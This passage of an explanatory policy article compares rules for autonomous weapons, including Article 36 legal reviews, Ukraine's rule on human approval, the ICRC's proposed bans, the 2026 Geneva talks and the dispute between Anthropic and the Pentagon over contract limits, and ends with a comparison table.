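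Article 36 doesn't say how to carry out a review, and states don't have to disclose the result to anyone. These gaps matter more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle, because recognition software that is reliable on a front line may be wrong about most of the people it flags in a village. A lawyer's approval therefore means little unless it specifies where the army may use the weapon.

Software also changes faster than most weapons. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on improving these reviews, treats the speed of change in battlefield technology as a familiar problem. If a review takes two months and engineers retrain the software every two weeks to recognise new camouflage, the version the lawyers studied is four versions old by the time they finish. They could instead approve a range of changes in advance, but that works only if testers can tell when a change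 falls outside it.

Reviews may also miss software that recommends targets, because it isn't a weapon in the usual sense. CSIS would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. A review could then consider, for example, whether officers who receive 300 recommendations a day have time to check them.

### Ukraine's rule on final approval

Ukraine officially requires a person to approve an attack at the final stage. A drone may still search by itself, and guide itself on the final approach once a pilot has picked a target.

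It is less clear what the pilot has approved. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto an army truck, the truck passes behind a bus, and the software follows the bus instead. The pilot approved an attack on the truck, and by then jamming may have cut the link needed to intervene. The drone can therefore hit something no one approved, even though a person judged a target as the rule requires.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a 2025 attack on Russian airfields, is another borderline case. According to the Federalist Society article, engineers trained the drones on photographs of Russian aircraft so that they could strike even after losing their signal. The attack followed the rule if a pilot had already chosen a particular bomber, but probably not if the software chose among the parked bombers. Even then, people had picked an airfield where almost everything worth hitting was a military aircraft.

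If the "Terminator mode" test of 2024 happened as its maker described, either the rule had an exception for experiments or somebody broke it. Drone makers and analysts have described the rule without giving its exact wording. But the rule comes from a country fighting for survival with too few soldiers, which is evidence against the claim that no army under such pressure would keep people involved.

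### What the Red Cross would ban

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't adequately predict, understand and explain, and those that target people. It proposes that all others attack only certain objects, such as those that are military targets by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, preferably where there are no civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

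The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its blog on 3 December, argues that states urgently need to reconsider a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, because machines should not decide who lives or dies. States did not adopt this ban at the Geneva conference that ended on 21 November.

The ICRC's practical reasons are stronger than this moral argument, which would also apply to artillery shells. It is very difficult for machines to recognise civilians, surrender and injury, and a ban would work even if nobody could measure how often the machines fail.

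It could still be hard to say which weapons the ban covers. An anti-tank weapon is aimed at an object, although it usually kills the people inside. A manufacturer might also claim that its drone attacks rifles, not the people carrying them. A treaty would have to ban such drones without banning anti-tank weapons.

Predictability is a matter of degree too. Testers may be able to predict that a weapon will wrongly attack in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, but not in which one. Whether such a weapon is predictable enough depends on where the army sends it and how many deaths people will accept.

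### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted states to agree on what people must do in an attack, which might be easier than defining autonomy. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control.

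States disagree partly about what a person has to control. Suppose a commander sends ten drones without radio links to spend an hour over an empty plain, attacking any tanks that appear. Twenty minutes later, refugees on tractors enter the area. Under the American standard, the commander may have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the place and time carefully. Someone who thinks control requires a way to intervene would say that nobody controls the drones, because nobody can call them back. Others would count limits set in advance as control, but would want a smaller area or a shorter time.

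The experts' draft has used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which contains both camps' preferred words but doesn't settle what each context requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes talks in which one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for either such judgement and control or meaningful human control. Some participants also complained that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability and reliability.

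Russia's official position is that losing meaningful human control would be unacceptable, according to the Federalist Society article, yet Russia has consistently rejected international rules to protect that control. Its forces have probably already fielded an autonomous weapon, the V2U.

Even states that agreed on a definition would need other safeguards. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) combines meaningful human control with limits on a system's design and with oversight throughout its life. This is sensible because an operator can't control a weapon that behaves differently from the one described in training.

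### What the Geneva conference decided

The November 2026 decision gives governments two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, in the words of the *Guardian*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). It leaves open whether the new rules will be legally binding. Governments previously had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", so they have moved from listing what an agreement might contain to drafting one.

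The drafters can start from the elements in the experts' September report, which Turkey called "a solid basis" for the next stage, according to a United Nations transcript.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia also forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement.

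Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side and wanted governments to negotiate a treaty within one year. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Under its 2018 position paper, they must be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army could avoid such a ban by adding an off switch, so China can support one without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

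Treaty supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside this forum. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, had also called for completing that text "with a view to future negotiations".

Governments agreed treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, even though the United States, Russia and China didn't join. Such a treaty can make a weapon less acceptable even to countries that don't sign it. But members may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia decided to leave the mine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check, because inspectors can count mines but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software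 waits for human approval.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies can set conditions in their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its products in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions, as Liang describes.

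Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out forever. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its military decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide than about what the Pentagon should do now.

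On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

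Trump's memorandum of 5 June also barred companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system in government use without federal approval. The dispute was still going on that month, but Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the memorandum included a waiver for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was using.

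The Pentagon has a good reason not to let a supplier switch off a system during a battle, since soldiers' lives may depend on it. The Pentagon is also more accountable to voters than a company is. But these arguments are weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign a contract. A company that says its model isn't fit to choose targets is setting a limit much like the weight limit on Simpson and Müller's bridge, and the company may know more than the buyer about how the model fails.

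"Any lawful use" adds little protection of its own, because no law specifically prohibits autonomous weapons. Company conditions also have limited effect, because an army can buy from a less cautious supplier or adapt a free model, and a company may never learn how the military uses its product in secret operations.

### How the rules compare

An army would have a better case for relying on an autonomous weapon if it limited where, when and against what the weapon operates, had evidence that the weapon performs well enough, ensured that someone could intervene in time, named a person to answer for the weapon's use, and accepted checks by people outside the army. The American directive goes furthest on testing, and the ICRC goes furthest on limits. Outside checks get the least attention from all of them.

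| | Bounded use | Tested performance | Timely intervention | Named responsible person | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | Yes, but the commander sets the limits | Yes, without a required success rate | Partly; operators can deactivate the weapon but need not watch each attack | Partly; named offices approve the weapon, not each attack | No |
| **Senate draft (2026)** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Human responsibility, but no named person | Little; mostly records and an incident log |
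| **Article 36 legal review** | Only if the reviewers set limits | Not specified | No | No | No |
| **Ukraine's rule** | Not by itself | No | Yes, until the link is lost | In practice, whoever approves the attack | No |
| **ICRC proposal** | Yes | Requires predictable effects, but sets no test | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Geneva decision (2026)** | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
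| **Anthropic's condition** | Excludes fully autonomous weapons | The reason for the exclusion | Keeps a person involved | No | Slight; the company can refuse a contract |
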